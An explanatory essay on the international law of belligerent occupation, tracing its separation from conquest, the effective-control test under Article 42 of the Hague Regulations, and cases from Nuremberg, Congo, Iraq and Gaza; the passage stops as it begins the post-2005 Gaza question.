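# Legal criteria for belligerent occupation and conquest under international law

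## Invasion, occupation and annexation as different legal facts

Belligerent occupation is the legal status of territory that a foreign army has taken in war and governs without owning. Conquest is the older doctrine under which the victor could acquire such territory. The law separates three questions: who controls the territory, who has the right to it, and whether the state that lost it still exists. Ordinary speech doesn't, so a report that a country "has fallen" could mean a change in any of the three.

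The rest of this section depends on the difference between possession, which is a fact, and title, which is a right. A thief who drives off in a car possesses it, but the owner keeps title. Territory works in roughly the same way. An army can take possession of a province, but title passes only by a route the law accepts, such as a treaty ceding the land.

A state, in law, is a lasting body: a population on a defined territory under a government, able to sign treaties and owe debts in its own name. A government is the set of people and institutions that act for the state at a given moment. Governments fall all the time, and the state carries on with its treaties and its debts. The sovereign of a territory is the state with the legal right to govern it, whether or not that state controls it today. (On the modern view there is a further layer. Imseis (2023), in *Prolonged Occupation*, places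 sovereignty over occupied land in its people, and not in the leaders whom the occupier threw out.)

### One province, step by step

Tarn is an imaginary province of a state called Aravia. In peacetime Aravia has both possession of Tarn and title to it, and nobody needs to distinguish the two. Then the army of a neighbour, Belmark, crosses the border.

While the armies fight over Tarn, Belmark is only an invader. According to *Belligerent occupation* (2002), a lesson that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote for armed forces, enemy troops who stay or fight in a place have invaded it, but they occupy it only once they have established their authority there. Some law already protects the people of Tarn, including rules on humane treatment, but Belmark is not yet responsible for running the province. Aravia's police, courts and tax offices still answer to Aravia, as far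 as the fighting lets them work.

Suppose now that the Aravian army withdraws and Belmark's general starts issuing orders that people in Tarn obey. Belmark now has possession of Tarn, and occupation has begun. An American tribunal at Nuremberg, trying German generals after the Second World War, described occupation as "the exercise of governmental authority to the exclusion of the established government". Siegrist (2011), in *The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation*, quotes that passage and adds that occupation can cover a small part of a country and has no minimum duration. The shift from invasion to occupation may also be gradual, with no clear line between them, so the Tarn example is somewhat simplified.

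Belmark must now do the work of a government in Tarn, under restrictions that no ordinary government faces. Under the rules annexed to *Hague Convention IV* (1907), it must keep order. If it collects Aravia's taxes, it must pay for the administration of the province as Aravia did. It may not confiscate private property or make the residents swear allegiance. According to the ICRC lesson, they owe it none. The Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) also bars Belmark from moving its own civilians into Tarn. Aravia still holds title to the province, although it cannot govern it for now.

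Next, Belmark annexes Tarn when its parliament votes to make Tarn a Belmarkian district. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*, on Israel's presence in the Palestinian territory it has occupied since 1967, defines annexation as the forcible acquisition of occupied land by integrating it into the occupier's own territory. Annexation presupposes an intent to keep control permanently. An occupier can annex land by formal declaration, but settlements, roads and the steady extension of its own law can also amount to annexation without one.

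The vote does not give Belmark title to Tarn under international law. Even in 1907, when conquest could still give title, an occupier had to wait for a peace treaty or the enemy's complete defeat, and Aravia is still fighting. Under the present ban on acquiring territory by force, even complete victory would not give Belmark title. Tarn remains occupied Aravian territory, and annexing it is a separate wrong from any Belmark committed by invading. Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention preserves the residents' protections through any annexation. Imseis traces the article to the Second World War, when the Axis powers declared occupied lands their own and abuses of the population followed. Belmark's courts may well treat Tarn as Belmark's territory from the day of the vote, but this affects its status only under Belmark's law.

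Finally, Belmark takes the rest of Aravia, including the capital, and the cabinet flees abroad. Aravia still exists as a state, and all of its territory is now under occupation. When German forces overran much of Europe in the Second World War, a government in exile could still act as the keeper of its state's sovereignty. For Aravia itself to end, something more would have to happen. Under the older doctrine of debellatio, total defeat was enough, meaning that the state's institutions were gone and no ally was still fighting. There would then be no ousted sovereign for whom anyone could hold Tarn, and the rules of occupation would lose much of their purpose.

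So possession changed once in this story, when the general's orders began to stick. Title, under present law, never changed.

### When facts make law

Facts on the ground are enough to begin an occupation, without a treaty, vote or proclamation. Under what lawyers call the principle of effectiveness, the law attaches consequences to established facts whether or not anyone had a right to bring them about. Siegrist bases the whole concept of belligerent occupation on this principle, citing the word "actually" in the Hague definition of occupied territory.

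The principle of effectiveness also appears in the law on secession, where its consequences are very different. *The State as a 'primary fact'* (Christakis, 2009) sets out the view that, outside the colonial context, effectiveness is the only criterion for the birth of a new state. On this view, secession is a question of fact, and a breakaway region that meets the conditions of statehood is a state. Those who establish it gain a legal standing they lacked before, whereas those who establish an occupation mostly take on obligations.

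Effective control determines whether an occupation exists, but it does not give the occupier title to the territory. Nineteenth-century lawyers largely accepted that effective control could create rights, including title to conquered land. The opposing positions are expressed in two Latin maxims, *ex factis jus oritur* (law arises from facts) and *ex injuria jus non oritur* (no right arises from a wrong). The ICJ has firmly adopted the second position on occupation. In its opinion on Israel's occupation, which had by then lasted more than 57 years, the Court held that occupation cannot transfer title or widen the occupier's powers, however long it lasts.

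### How occupation separated from conquest

In the eighteenth century hardly anyone distinguished occupation from annexation. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that a victor should leave private people their property, which was an advance, but he assumed that the conquered province itself passed to the victor and that a peace treaty made the acquisition secure. Arai-Takahashi (2012), in *Preoccupied with occupation*, finds no concept of belligerent occupation in a leading German treatise of 1789 by Georg Friedrich von Martens. Von Martens wrote that a conqueror had no duty to keep the conquered country's constitution or the privileges that its old sovereign had granted.

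British forces seized Castine, in what is now Maine, during the War of 1812. In 1819 the United States Supreme Court had to decide how American customs law applied to goods imported during the occupation. It held that Castine had been a foreign port for customs purposes. American sovereignty over the town was suspended, and the inhabitants had passed under a "temporary allegiance" to Britain, bound only by the laws Britain chose to impose. A year earlier, France's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion about Catalonia, which French troops had occupied. It reasoned that occupation had not made the land French because no public authority had ever passed an act of union.

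The French ruling was closer to where European law was heading. Arai-Takahashi dates the conceptual split to the decades after the Congress of Vienna of 1814–15, the settlement that ended the Napoleonic Wars, and ties it to the spread of nation-states. The link is fairly intuitive, since defeating a prince may settle who owns his province, but one lost campaign looks like a poor reason for a nation to lose part of its territory.

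August Wilhelm Heffter, a law professor in Berlin, turned this into doctrine in 1844. He argued that until the enemy is completely defeated, an invader takes over the old government's rights only in fact, and those rights are merely suspended. But he still allowed an occupier who expected to keep the land to govern it much as he pleased. The Italian jurist Pasquale Fiore went further in 1865, arguing that the occupier must also leave the nation's laws and institutions in place. Armies were slower to accept the distinction between occupation and sovereignty. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the German governor-general of Alsace told its people that the occupation had, by itself, withdrawn them from French sovereignty.

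That war led governments to write the rules down. In 1874, delegates at a Brussels conference initiated by Tsar Alexander II of Russia drew up a *Project of an International Declaration concerning the Laws and Customs of War*, usually known as the Brussels Declaration. Its second article describes the authority of the legitimate power as "suspended", and its third requires the occupier to keep the peacetime laws unless change is necessary. The seventh makes the occupying state only an "administrator and usufructuary" of public land and buildings. A usufructuary may use another's property and take its produce but must preserve the property itself, so the occupier may sell timber from a state forest but not the forest. States never ratified the Declaration, but its definition of occupation passed almost unaltered into the Hague Regulations, which a peace conference at The Hague adopted in 1899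 and a second revised in 1907.

European states agreed that occupation would not transfer sovereignty, but they applied this rule only within Europe. Elsewhere, colonial powers denied that the peoples they conquered had any sovereignty to preserve, and they continued to take title by force. Arai-Takahashi treats this exclusion as built into the structure of the law of occupation, which did not apply to colonial conquest until decolonisation after 1945.

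### Where the rules are, and why Article 43 matters most

The Hague Regulations are still the starting point. The Fourth Geneva Convention supplements them with far more detail on the treatment of civilians. Customary law underlies both, and consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as binding. Custom matters here because *Hague Convention IV* applies only if every state in the war has joined it, which would leave large gaps. But the ICJ has held that the Regulations have become customary law, and it applied them to Israel on that basis. Court decisions clarify much that the texts leave vague.

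Of these rules, Article 43 of the Regulations shows most clearly that the occupier's position is provisional. Its opening words call the ousted government the "legitimate power" and treat the occupier's authority as acquired only "in fact". The occupier must do what it can to bring back order and safety and then maintain them. It must also keep to the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented" from doing so. The authentic French text is broader than the English translation because it refers to *la vie publique* (public life) rather than only "safety". The occupier's duty therefore covers the ordinary running of society as well as public order.

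The second duty would make little sense if occupation transferred title, because a new owner has no reason to keep the old owner's laws. Imseis reads the article as showing that the occupation has interrupted the people's sovereignty without abolishing it, and quotes the jurist Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote in 1917 that there is not "an atom of sovereignty in the authority of the occupant". An arbitrator dividing up the Ottoman public debt likewise concluded in 1925 that occupation before peace was made could not, on its own, transfer sovereignty.

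The wording about existing law was a compromise. Arai-Takahashi recounts that delegates at the 1899 negotiations split over whether to keep the Brussels article on preserving local law. Some thought it protected small powers, which were the most likely to be occupied. Others wanted to drop it and give occupiers more freedom in return for specific obligations. The article survived a first vote by 13 to 10, with one abstention. Two days later the French delegate, Bihourd, proposed merging it with the neighbouring article using the phrase "unless absolutely prevented", and everyone agreed.

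Jurists came to read that phrase as meaning necessity, and occupiers have tended to claim necessity when it suited them. During the First World War, the German authorities in Belgium read Article 43 as a grant of broad legislative power, and in 1917 they split the country's administration into Flemish and Walloon halves. After the war, a Belgian appeal court took the opposite view, holding that an occupier's orders "are not laws", only military commands with no legal value. Neither reading fits the text very well. Article 43 allows some law-making, since no one can keep order in a province for years without it, but the occupier has this power only for that task and only while the task lasts.

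### What a finding of occupation is for

Classifying a territory as occupied assigns duties to whoever holds power over its civilians, without implying that the occupier has won the war or was wrong to fight it. The ICJ describes the core duty as administering the territory for the benefit of the local population, and holds that an occupier's powers and duties do not depend on how the occupation came about. An army that invaded without any justification therefore owes residents the same duties as one that crossed the border in self-defence. Imseis gives the standard reason: if the duties depended on who was to blame for the war, each side would accuse the other and feel freer to ignore them. Whether the occupier may lawfully stay is a separate question, which the Court answers from the rules on the use of force and on self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political future.

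*A Binary in Crisis* (Pearce 2025), a post for the American Branch of the International Law Association, describes occupation as "severing the bond between sovereignty and control of territory". Normally the state that controls a place is also answerable for it. Once an invader has pushed out the old government, that government cannot protect the residents, and the new power has no tie of its own to them. Occupation law therefore makes the occupier responsible for services such as the water supply and the courts.

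Occupation imposes legal duties on the occupier, so states that hold foreign land often deny that they are occupying it. Israel told the United Nations in 1990 that Jerusalem "is not, in any part, 'occupied territory'". If the occupier's own description settled the matter, the protections of occupation law would disappear wherever an occupier meant to stay. This is a strong argument for a test based only on facts.

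The same purpose explains how the ICJ handled a clause of the Fourth Geneva Convention under which some of an occupier's obligations lapse one year after the general close of military operations. The drafters had assumed that local authorities would be governing again by then. The Court held that the obligations continue where local authorities have not resumed governing, because the occupier still exercises that power.

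## The effective-control test for occupation

A foreign army becomes an occupier when it controls territory firmly enough to govern it. Lawyers call this standard effective control and derive it from Article 42 of the Hague Regulations. They still disagree about how much control the standard requires. The disagreement matters because an army that falls just short of the standard does not have most of an occupier's duties.

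The phrase "effective control" appears in no treaty. In *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*, the ICRC lawyer Tristan Ferraro (2012) connects the word "effective" with the Brussels conference of 1874, where delegates repeatedly compared occupation to naval blockade. To close an enemy port, a navy had to keep ships there, not just announce that the port was closed. Most delegates thought occupation similarly required forces on the ground, and they rejected a German proposal under which it could exist without them.

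### Article 42, phrase by phrase

Under the article's first sentence, territory counts as occupied "when it is actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The second sentence limits the occupation to territory where that authority "has been established and can be exercised".

In the effective-control test, "territory" means land, and an area as small as a single border village can be occupied. Air supremacy does not amount to occupation, because pilots cannot run courts or keep order on the ground.

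The word "actually" ties occupation to the facts, in line with the principle of effectiveness.

"Authority" is vaguer. Ferraro takes it to mean the functions of a government, reasoning that occupation concerns the political direction of a place. For example, soldiers at a roadblock have power over each driver they stop, but they may have no control over the district's police or tax office.

A "hostile army" is a foreign army that the local government has not agreed to admit. It need not have met any resistance, since the Geneva Conventions of 1949 expressly cover occupations that nobody opposed by force. Troops whom a government has genuinely invited are not occupiers, however many there are.

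The closing words are the most disputed. "Has been established" refers to what the army has done, while "can be exercised" refers to what it is able to do. Lawyers disagree about whether an army is an occupier if it has driven out the old government and is able to govern but does not do so.

### Ferraro's three conditions

Ferraro turns the article into a test with three conditions, all of which must hold at once:

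- A state's armed forces are in foreign territory, and the government that was effective there when they invaded has not consented.
- Their presence has made that government substantially or completely unable to exercise its powers, or could do so.
- They are in a position to exercise authority there in its place.

For the first condition, Ferraro counts the consent of the government that actually ran the territory just before the invasion, rather than one with a better legal claim but no power, partly to keep endless arguments about legitimacy out of the test. He also requires the consent to be genuine, valid and explicit. Silence is not enough, since a government may choose not to fight only because resistance would be hopeless. Where consent is doubtful, as it usually is when the invader installed the government giving it, he presumes there was none. He likewise presumes a lack of consent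 in a failed state, which has no working government to give it. It is less clear how his second condition applies there, since the invader has nobody to displace.

The second condition can be met even if the old administration still functions. Several articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention assume that local officials keep working, and Ferraro distinguishes two ways they might. Under what he calls vertical sharing of authority, the occupier leaves some matters to local officials but could take back those matters. Under horizontal sharing, the two sides compete and the foreign army cannot simply overrule the locals, which casts doubt on its control. Israel's Supreme Court similarly held in *Tsemel v. Minister of Defence* that an army can leave officials of the former government in place without weakening the case that it has effective control.

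A force can be in a position to govern a territory without stationing soldiers throughout it. RULAC's *Military occupation*, an entry in an online guide to armed conflicts, explains that troops at strategic points are enough if their commander can send them elsewhere within a reasonable time. The number of troops needed depends on the terrain, the population density and the strength of the resistance. Yoram Dinstein, who wrote a standard treatise on occupation, thinks nobody can fix the number in advance.

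In principle the same test also dates the end of an occupation, which comes when any one of the three conditions fails.

The British *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004) has only two conditions. The former government must have lost the ability to exercise its authority publicly in the area, and the occupying power must be in a position to substitute its own. The manual omits lack of consent as a condition, presumably because soldiers who consult it about enemy territory already know they are there without consent. Otherwise its test looks almost the same as Ferraro's, and Ferraro cites the manual in support of his.

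Ferraro's second condition is met if the invader *could* disable the local government, whereas the manual requires that the government has in fact stopped functioning in public. An invader that leaves a cabinet in office and supervises it from a nearby barracks meets Ferraro's condition but may not meet the manual's. The third element in RULAC's summary of the same law is that the occupying forces "impose their own authority", which on its face requires them to govern, even though RULAC cites Ferraro for the test.

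### Other meanings of "effective control"

Two other branches of international law also use the phrase "effective control," but for different questions, and writers often misapply rulings from one branch to another.

Suppose Belmark's soldiers hold the main town of Tarn and pay a local militia to patrol the villages. Under occupation law, the test is whether Belmark can govern the town and the villages in place of Aravia.

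A human rights court instead decides whether the residents can hold Belmark to its human rights treaties even though they live outside its borders. In *Loizidou v. Turkey*, a case about northern Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state's treaty duties can extend to an area abroad that it effectively controls, whether or not it gained that control lawfully. This test does not require hostility, so an invited army could meet it without being an occupier.

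The law of state responsibility determines whether Belmark is responsible for the militia's conduct. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ had to decide whether abuses by the Nicaraguan contra rebels were legally acts of the United States, which had financed, trained and equipped the rebels. The Court held that this support was not enough unless the United States also had effective control of the particular operations in which the rebels committed the abuses.

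Ferraro distinguishes the last of these from occupation by treating control of a group and control of territory as separate steps, each needing its own proof. Belmark might therefore not be legally responsible for a massacre as its own act, because it never directed the militia's operation, but it might still have breached an occupier's duty to protect the villagers from it.

### Able to govern, or actually governing

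German troops invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940 and met little resistance. Germany let the Danish government carry on, and Danish ministers ran the country's daily affairs for more than three years. The stricter reading of Article 42 requires an occupier to actually govern, which would mean that Germany was not occupying Denmark in that period. Ferraro treats this as a reason to reject that reading. The example is good but not conclusive, because someone who holds the stricter view could reply that the ministers governed by German permission, so Germany was exercising authority through them.

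His argument from incentives is stronger. If an army owes duties only once it starts to govern, it can avoid them by refusing to govern. The residents would then have no government, because the invasion has disabled their old one and the army has not replaced it. *Occupation and Other Forms of Administration of Foreign Territory* (Ferraro, 2012), the report of three expert meetings, observes that most past occupants found some ground for claiming that occupation law did not apply to them. Michael Bothe, a German professor of international law, made a similar argument in a published debate with Sassòli (2012), in *A plea in defence of Pictet*. Bothe pictured residents waiting for protection until the invading commander had settled into the provincial governor's office and dictated a declaration of his powers. If occupation began only then, he argued, its start would depend on the commander's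 goodwill.

The stricter reading still has some merit. The text includes the words "actually placed" and "has been established", and ability alone is far too broad a criterion, since many states could overrun a small neighbour and nobody thinks that they occupy it. Ferraro accepts this and counts ability only where the army has invaded, is present, and has subdued the local government or could do so. These limits answer most of the objection, but ability is still difficult to prove, because a court can read decrees and interview governors but has to infer what an army could have done.

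The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) combined the two approaches in *Naletilić* (2003). Mladen Naletilić and Vinko Martinović had commanded Bosnian Croat troops in the fighting around Mostar in 1993, and some of the charges against them depended on whether the places concerned were occupied. The trial chamber offered five guidelines. It asked whether the old authorities had lost the ability to function publicly, with the occupier in a position to replace them; whether the enemy's forces had surrendered, withdrawn or been defeated; whether the occupier had enough troops present, or able to arrive within a reasonable time; whether it had set up a temporary administration; and whether it had issued orders to civilians and enforced them.

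The first and third guidelines concern what the occupier could do, and the last two concern what it did. Ferraro treats some of the guidelines as conditions and others as evidence that an army has met those conditions. A working administration is strong evidence of control, but an army can have control without one. This seems right, and the chamber introduced the list only as "some assistance". A court that required every item on the list would be applying the stricter test.

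#### Ituri and the rest of north-eastern Congo

The ICJ came closest to the stricter reading in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*. Ugandan troops were at first in eastern Congo with the government's permission, to fight rebels near the border. After Congo withdrew its consent in 1998, they stayed, advanced and seized towns and airports across the north-east. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), Congo brought its case on 23 June 1999 and argued that Uganda was occupying a wide stretch of the country. Uganda replied that it had only a small force at strategic locations and that Congolese rebel movements were running the territory.

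In Armed Activities (DRC v. Uganda), the International Court of Justice asked whether Uganda's authority "was in fact established and exercised". Ugandan troops had to have substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese government, not merely been stationed in particular places. The Court added that an occupier need not have set up a structured military administration, so its test was less demanding than some critics suggest.

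In June 1999 General James Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, created a new province called Kibali-Ituri and appointed its governor. This was clear evidence that Uganda exercised governmental authority in the district of Ituri, and the Court held that Uganda was the occupying power there. Outside Ituri, the Court found no specific evidence of Ugandan authority and found that Uganda did not control the rebels who governed much of the area. It therefore rejected the claim of occupation there, including in places where Ugandan soldiers held the airport.

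Judge Pieter Kooijmans (2005), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, agreed about Ituri but thought the test too narrow elsewhere. He observed that modern occupiers rarely set up a military government, preferring to leave governing to rebel movements or transitional bodies, or to set up nothing at all. In his view, it made no legal difference whether Uganda governed directly or left much of the governing to local forces. Uganda had final authority because its troops held the places from which the Congolese government would have had to govern. He accepted, however, that self-defence had justified Uganda's operations until the beginning of September 1998.

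In a separate opinion published by the ICJ (2005), Judge Gonzalo Parra-Aranguren held the opposite view, that Uganda was not an occupying power even in Kibali-Ituri. Judges applying the same article to the same record reached three different answers about how much of Congo Uganda had occupied, which gives some idea of how loose the test is.

Ferraro argues that the majority departed from settled law, under which the test is the ability to govern. The judgment also produces an awkward result on its facts. Uganda was answerable as an occupier only in the district where a Ugandan general had appointed a governor, and it might have escaped an occupier's duties there too if he had appointed nobody. But Kooijmans's alternative also has a weakness, because a garrison at an airport may control very little beyond the perimeter fence. His approach works for a town whose government offices the army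 has seized, but it is less convincing for the hundreds of kilometres of forest between one such town and the next.

According to *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a note on the Court's later judgment on reparations, the Court treated Uganda's liability differently inside and outside Ituri. Inside the district, Uganda had owed a duty of vigilance, which covered harm by people who were not Ugandan soldiers, and the Court required Uganda to show that a given injury had not resulted from a failure in that duty. Elsewhere, Uganda remained liable for its own forces' violations but had no general duty to protect residents from others.

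### How much resistance an occupation can survive

*United States v. List* (1948), often called the Hostages case, is the main authority on how resistance affects occupation. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other German generals, chiefly for the mass execution of civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks in Greece and Yugoslavia. Because partisans had at times held whole districts of both countries, the tribunal had to decide whether Germany had remained an occupier throughout.

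The tribunal described occupation as presupposing "the destruction of the organized resistance" and an administration able to keep order. Yugoslavia looks doubtful on that wording alone, but the tribunal found that the occupation continued because the partisans held their districts only temporarily and German forces could retake any district of Greece or Yugoslavia "at any time they desired". Ferraro relies on this reasoning because, like his third condition, it concerns what the occupying forces are able to do.

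The ruling bound the generals to an occupier's duties, and the tribunal sentenced List to life imprisonment. The ruling also weakened the partisans' legal position; the tribunal regarded most of them as unlawful fighters whom the Germans could punish with death. An occupier can therefore have reasons to want territory classified as occupied.

The finding that the Germans could retake partisan-held territory in Yugoslavia "at any time" overstated German control. Partisans ran a liberated zone around Užice for about two months in the autumn of 1941 and a larger one around Bihać from late 1942, and the Germans and their allies needed major offensives with several divisions to clear each one.

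Later statements of the rule distinguish more carefully between resistance and loss of control. Under the *Naletilić* guidelines, battle areas are not occupied, but sporadic local resistance, "even successful", does not end an occupation. Under the British manual, an occupation survives a temporarily successful rebellion if the legitimate government has not effectively regained authority and the occupant suppresses the rebels at once. Ferraro adds that if foreign troops need significant combat operations to retake an area from resistance forces, the area is not occupied until they have restored control. By that standard, Užice and Bihać were probably not under German occupation while the partisans held them, although Belgrade remained occupied.

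A country can therefore contain both occupied and unoccupied areas, and the boundary can move from week to week, because Article 42's second sentence limits an occupation to the places where the army's authority extends. It also makes little sense to impose an occupier's duties, such as keeping order and supplying hospitals, on an army for a valley it cannot enter. Small gaps in control matter less. Under the American field manual of 1956, a fort that holds out inside an occupied district does not undo the occupation of the land around it, as long as the fort is under attack.

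### Protections that begin during invasion

If occupation requires this much control, civilians may spend days or weeks in the hands of an invading army before the territory counts as occupied. Jean Pictet, who edited the ICRC's 1958 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention, argued that the Convention left no such gap. Even a patrol that did not intend to stay, he wrote, "must respect the Conventions in its dealings with the civilians it meets". On this theory, control over a person is enough for the Convention's rules on occupied territory to apply, whereas the Hague Regulations require control over land.

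Pictet was responding to a flaw in the Convention's structure. As Sassòli explains, most of its protections for civilians in enemy hands apply only in a belligerent's own territory and in occupied territory. A villager whom invading troops seize on the second day of a war is in neither. Read literally, the Convention's bans on torturing her, taking her hostage or deporting her would not apply until the invasion became an occupation. Sassòli finds it unimaginable that the drafters wanted this. The literal reading would also leave invaders with no legal basis under the Convention for detaining civilians who threatened their security.

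Marten Zwanenburg, a legal adviser at the Dutch defence ministry, took the other side in the same debate. He pointed out that the Convention refers to people in the hands of an "Occupying Power", which suggests that an occupation must exist before anyone can fall into the occupier's hands. Nothing in the drafting records indicates that states meant to replace the Hague definition. A patrol could not care for orphans or run an epidemic service, both duties of an occupier under the Convention. Applying only some of the rules would leave commanders unsure which ones applied. He also worried that governments, which already avoid the occupier's label, would probably resist a looser definition even more.

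Bothe took a middle position. He imagined a tank driver who passes a burning house on the way to a battle a kilometre ahead. The driver must not shoot at the firefighters but has no duty to stop and help them. Bothe would rely on other law to protect people in the invader's hands, especially Article 75 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977, which lists minimum guarantees for anyone in the power of a party to a conflict. Sassòli accepted that such rules exist but thought them less detailed, and some states deny that human rights law applies abroad.

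Sassòli gave a reasonable answer to the point about schools and hospitals, which is that most of the positive duties require only what is feasible. An occupier must maintain health services "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", and a patrol has few means. He also argued, more boldly, that any soldier holding a prisoner controls at least the ground on which the two are standing, and that this ground could count as occupied. This makes "territory" too broad to be useful, since nobody governs a few square metres of road. His fallback, a sliding scale, was more persuasive. The ban on deportation would apply as soon as the invader is able to deport someone, and the duty to support schools would apply much later.

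The ICTY had already used a version of the theory in *Naletilić*. The trial chamber held that the rules protecting individuals did not depend on the occupier having actual authority over the territory, but it kept the full test for the rules on property. Sassòli doubted this distinction because it would delay the ban on requisitioning hospitals while bringing forward the duties on children's education, merely because the education rules mention people.

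The ICRC's updated Commentary of 2025 adopts something close to the sliding scale. *GC IV*, an EJIL: Talk! blog post on the internment of civilians, quotes its view that there are "good reasons to apply some occupation rules during the invasion phase". Duties to refrain from certain acts, and rules that protect individuals, can apply immediately. Duties to provide services, and rules about governing, take effect gradually as the foreign forces consolidate control. The Commentary includes Article 78 of the Convention, on the grounds and procedure for interning civilians, among the rules that can apply immediately. Just Security reports that the Commentary also finds no geographical limit in the Convention's definition of protected persons, which undercuts the argument that an invader may send detainees to a third country before occupation begins.

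States have not formally accepted this reading, and the EJIL: Talk! post concedes that one could contest it as a matter of binding law. The case for it is still strong, because some invasions never become occupations. The post gives the example of Afghanistan between October 2001 and June 2002, when the United States and its partners held detainees in an international war that lawyers did not classify as an occupation. Safeguards that applied only after an occupation was settled would never have taken effect there.

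None of this lowers the threshold in Article 42. The Lieber Institute's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* distinguishes an older "Hague" occupation, which requires established control of territory, from a newer "Geneva" occupation, which applies only to the particular activities the foreign power controls. The terms are useful, but calling both "occupation" invites confusion, because a detainee can have rights against an invading army on the first day of the war, while it is still unsettled who governs the province.

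### Iraq, April 2003 to June 2004

American, British and allied forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. On 9 April American troops took central Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein's government stopped functioning there. Over the next few days looters stripped ministries, hospitals and the national museum while foreign soldiers mostly looked on. If Baghdad was already occupied, the soldiers had a duty to prevent the looting as far as they could. Bothe thinks it is very hard to find a legal basis for such a duty without occupation.

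Two of Ferraro's conditions were plainly met in the capital by 9 April, because the Iraqi government had not consented to the invasion and could no longer govern. The third is harder to date. Ferraro notes that the start of the occupation has been difficult to fix because of the continuing fighting, the speed of the advance and early doubts about whether the troops could exert authority in parts of the country. Bothe's approach suggests an early date, since he argues that where the old government "just melts away" and nobody resists, the invader is very soon in a position to govern, whether it likes it or not.

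A test of actual government gives a later date. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body that ran Iraq, issued its first regulation on 16 May, assuming the powers of government. For Baghdad, the two tests could give dates as much as five weeks apart, and the worst of the looting happened in that interval. Critics of the stricter test worry about this kind of situation, in which no Iraqi government remained and the new power had not yet acknowledged being in charge.

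In a letter to the Security Council on 8 May 2003, the United States and Britain described the new Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq but avoided calling themselves occupiers. On 22 May, the Council's Resolution 1483 recognised their obligations "as occupying powers". Because occupation depends on facts, the resolution confirmed a status that already existed.

The answer also varied by area. British troops entered central Basra, in the south, on 6 April, a few days before Baghdad fell. The Kurdish region in the north had been outside Baghdad's control since 1991, and its own authorities welcomed the invasion. Ferraro proposes that the consent that matters is that of whoever effectively governed a place beforehand. On that view, the region was arguably never occupied, although Resolution 1483 made no exception for it. American marines attacked Fallujah, west of Baghdad, in April 2004,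 halted, and withdrew, leaving it largely in insurgents' hands until a much bigger assault that November. Under Ferraro's rule about significant combat operations, Fallujah was probably no longer occupied by May 2004, although Baghdad still was.

The occupation formally ended on 28 June 2004, when the Authority handed power to an interim Iraqi government under Iyad Allawi and dissolved itself. Roughly 140,000 American troops stayed, almost the same number as before, and foreign forces could still have overpowered any Iraqi institution that opposed them. The legal difference was that the Iraqi government now consented to their presence. Security Council Resolution 1546, adopted on 8 June, had declared that the occupation would end by 30 June and noted that the multinational force would remain at the new government's request.

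Some lawyers doubt that a government formed under occupation can freely consent to the occupier's troops. They cite Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which no agreement between an occupier and the local authorities can deprive residents of the Convention's protections. Ferraro replies that a representative government with real authority can emerge from an occupation, and cites Iraq in 2004 as an example, but he says the foreign forces must transfer actual power as well as formal authority. In his view, the Security Council's endorsement helps but is not decisive, because the Council cannot declare an occupation over if the facts show otherwise.

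In Resolution 1546, the Security Council undertook to end the force's mandate if Allawi's government asked, which gave it a power occupied governments lack. Ministers who relied on foreign soldiers for their own safety were unlikely to use this power soon. Even so, granting it transferred real authority, which makes 28 June a defensible date for the end of the occupation.

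## Control of a territory without troops in it

The occupation of Iraq ended in June 2004, although foreign troops stayed. Israel withdrew its troops from Gaza in 2005, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether its occupation continued without them. On the traditional view, the withdrawal ended the occupation because an occupier needs soldiers in the territory, or "boots on the ground".

### The strict view

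The European Court of Human Rights stated this requirement most directly in *Sargsyan v. Azerbaijan* (2015). Minas Sargsyan, an ethnic Armenian, had left the village of Gulistan in 1992, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He complained that Azerbaijan had neither let him return nor compensated him for his house. Gulistan is inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, on the north bank of a river. Azerbaijani troops held that bank, and forces of the breakaway Nagorno-Karabakh republic held the south bank, within shooting range of the village. There were mines around the village, and no civilians remained. Azerbaijan argued that it could not owe full human rights duties in a place it could hardly enter.

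The Court accepts that a state has fewer duties in any part of its land under the effective control of foreign forces or separatists, so it had to decide whether anyone had such control of Gulistan. It held that occupation requires foreign troops to be present and able to exercise control without the sovereign's consent. Forces that impose only a naval or air blockade "do not suffice". There were no foreign troops in Gulistan, so the village was not occupied and Azerbaijan remained fully responsible for it.

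The judgment is weaker authority than it looks. Nobody was blockading Gulistan, so the remark about blockades did not affect the result. The Court took it from expert opinion, chiefly Dinstein's treatise and Ferraro's report of expert meetings. According to a footnote in the judgment, most of those experts thought troops had to be present to *establish* an occupation. That leaves open whether an established occupation can continue after the troops leave.

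Other arguments support requiring troops on the ground better than this judgment does. Gül (2021), in *Is The Requirement Of 'Boots On The Ground' Necessary Anymore*, quotes Sassòli's argument that an occupier without control of the ground cannot protect and fulfil the rights entrusted to it. Dinstein likewise thinks that occupation cannot rest on naval or air power alone. Gül still rejects the requirement because a state can withdraw its soldiers to escape its duties while keeping much of its power. Gül quotes an Israeli commander who described looking for ways to control a territory "from the air" once holding it on the ground was no longer legitimate.

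### Gaza after 2005

Israel captured Gaza in 1967 and governed it through a military administration. By September 2005 it had withdrawn its army and removed the settlers from all 21 settlements there. Israel has maintained that this ended the occupation. It had no permanent garrison in Gaza and had abolished the military government, and from June 2007 the Islamist movement Hamas ran the police, the courts and the ministries.

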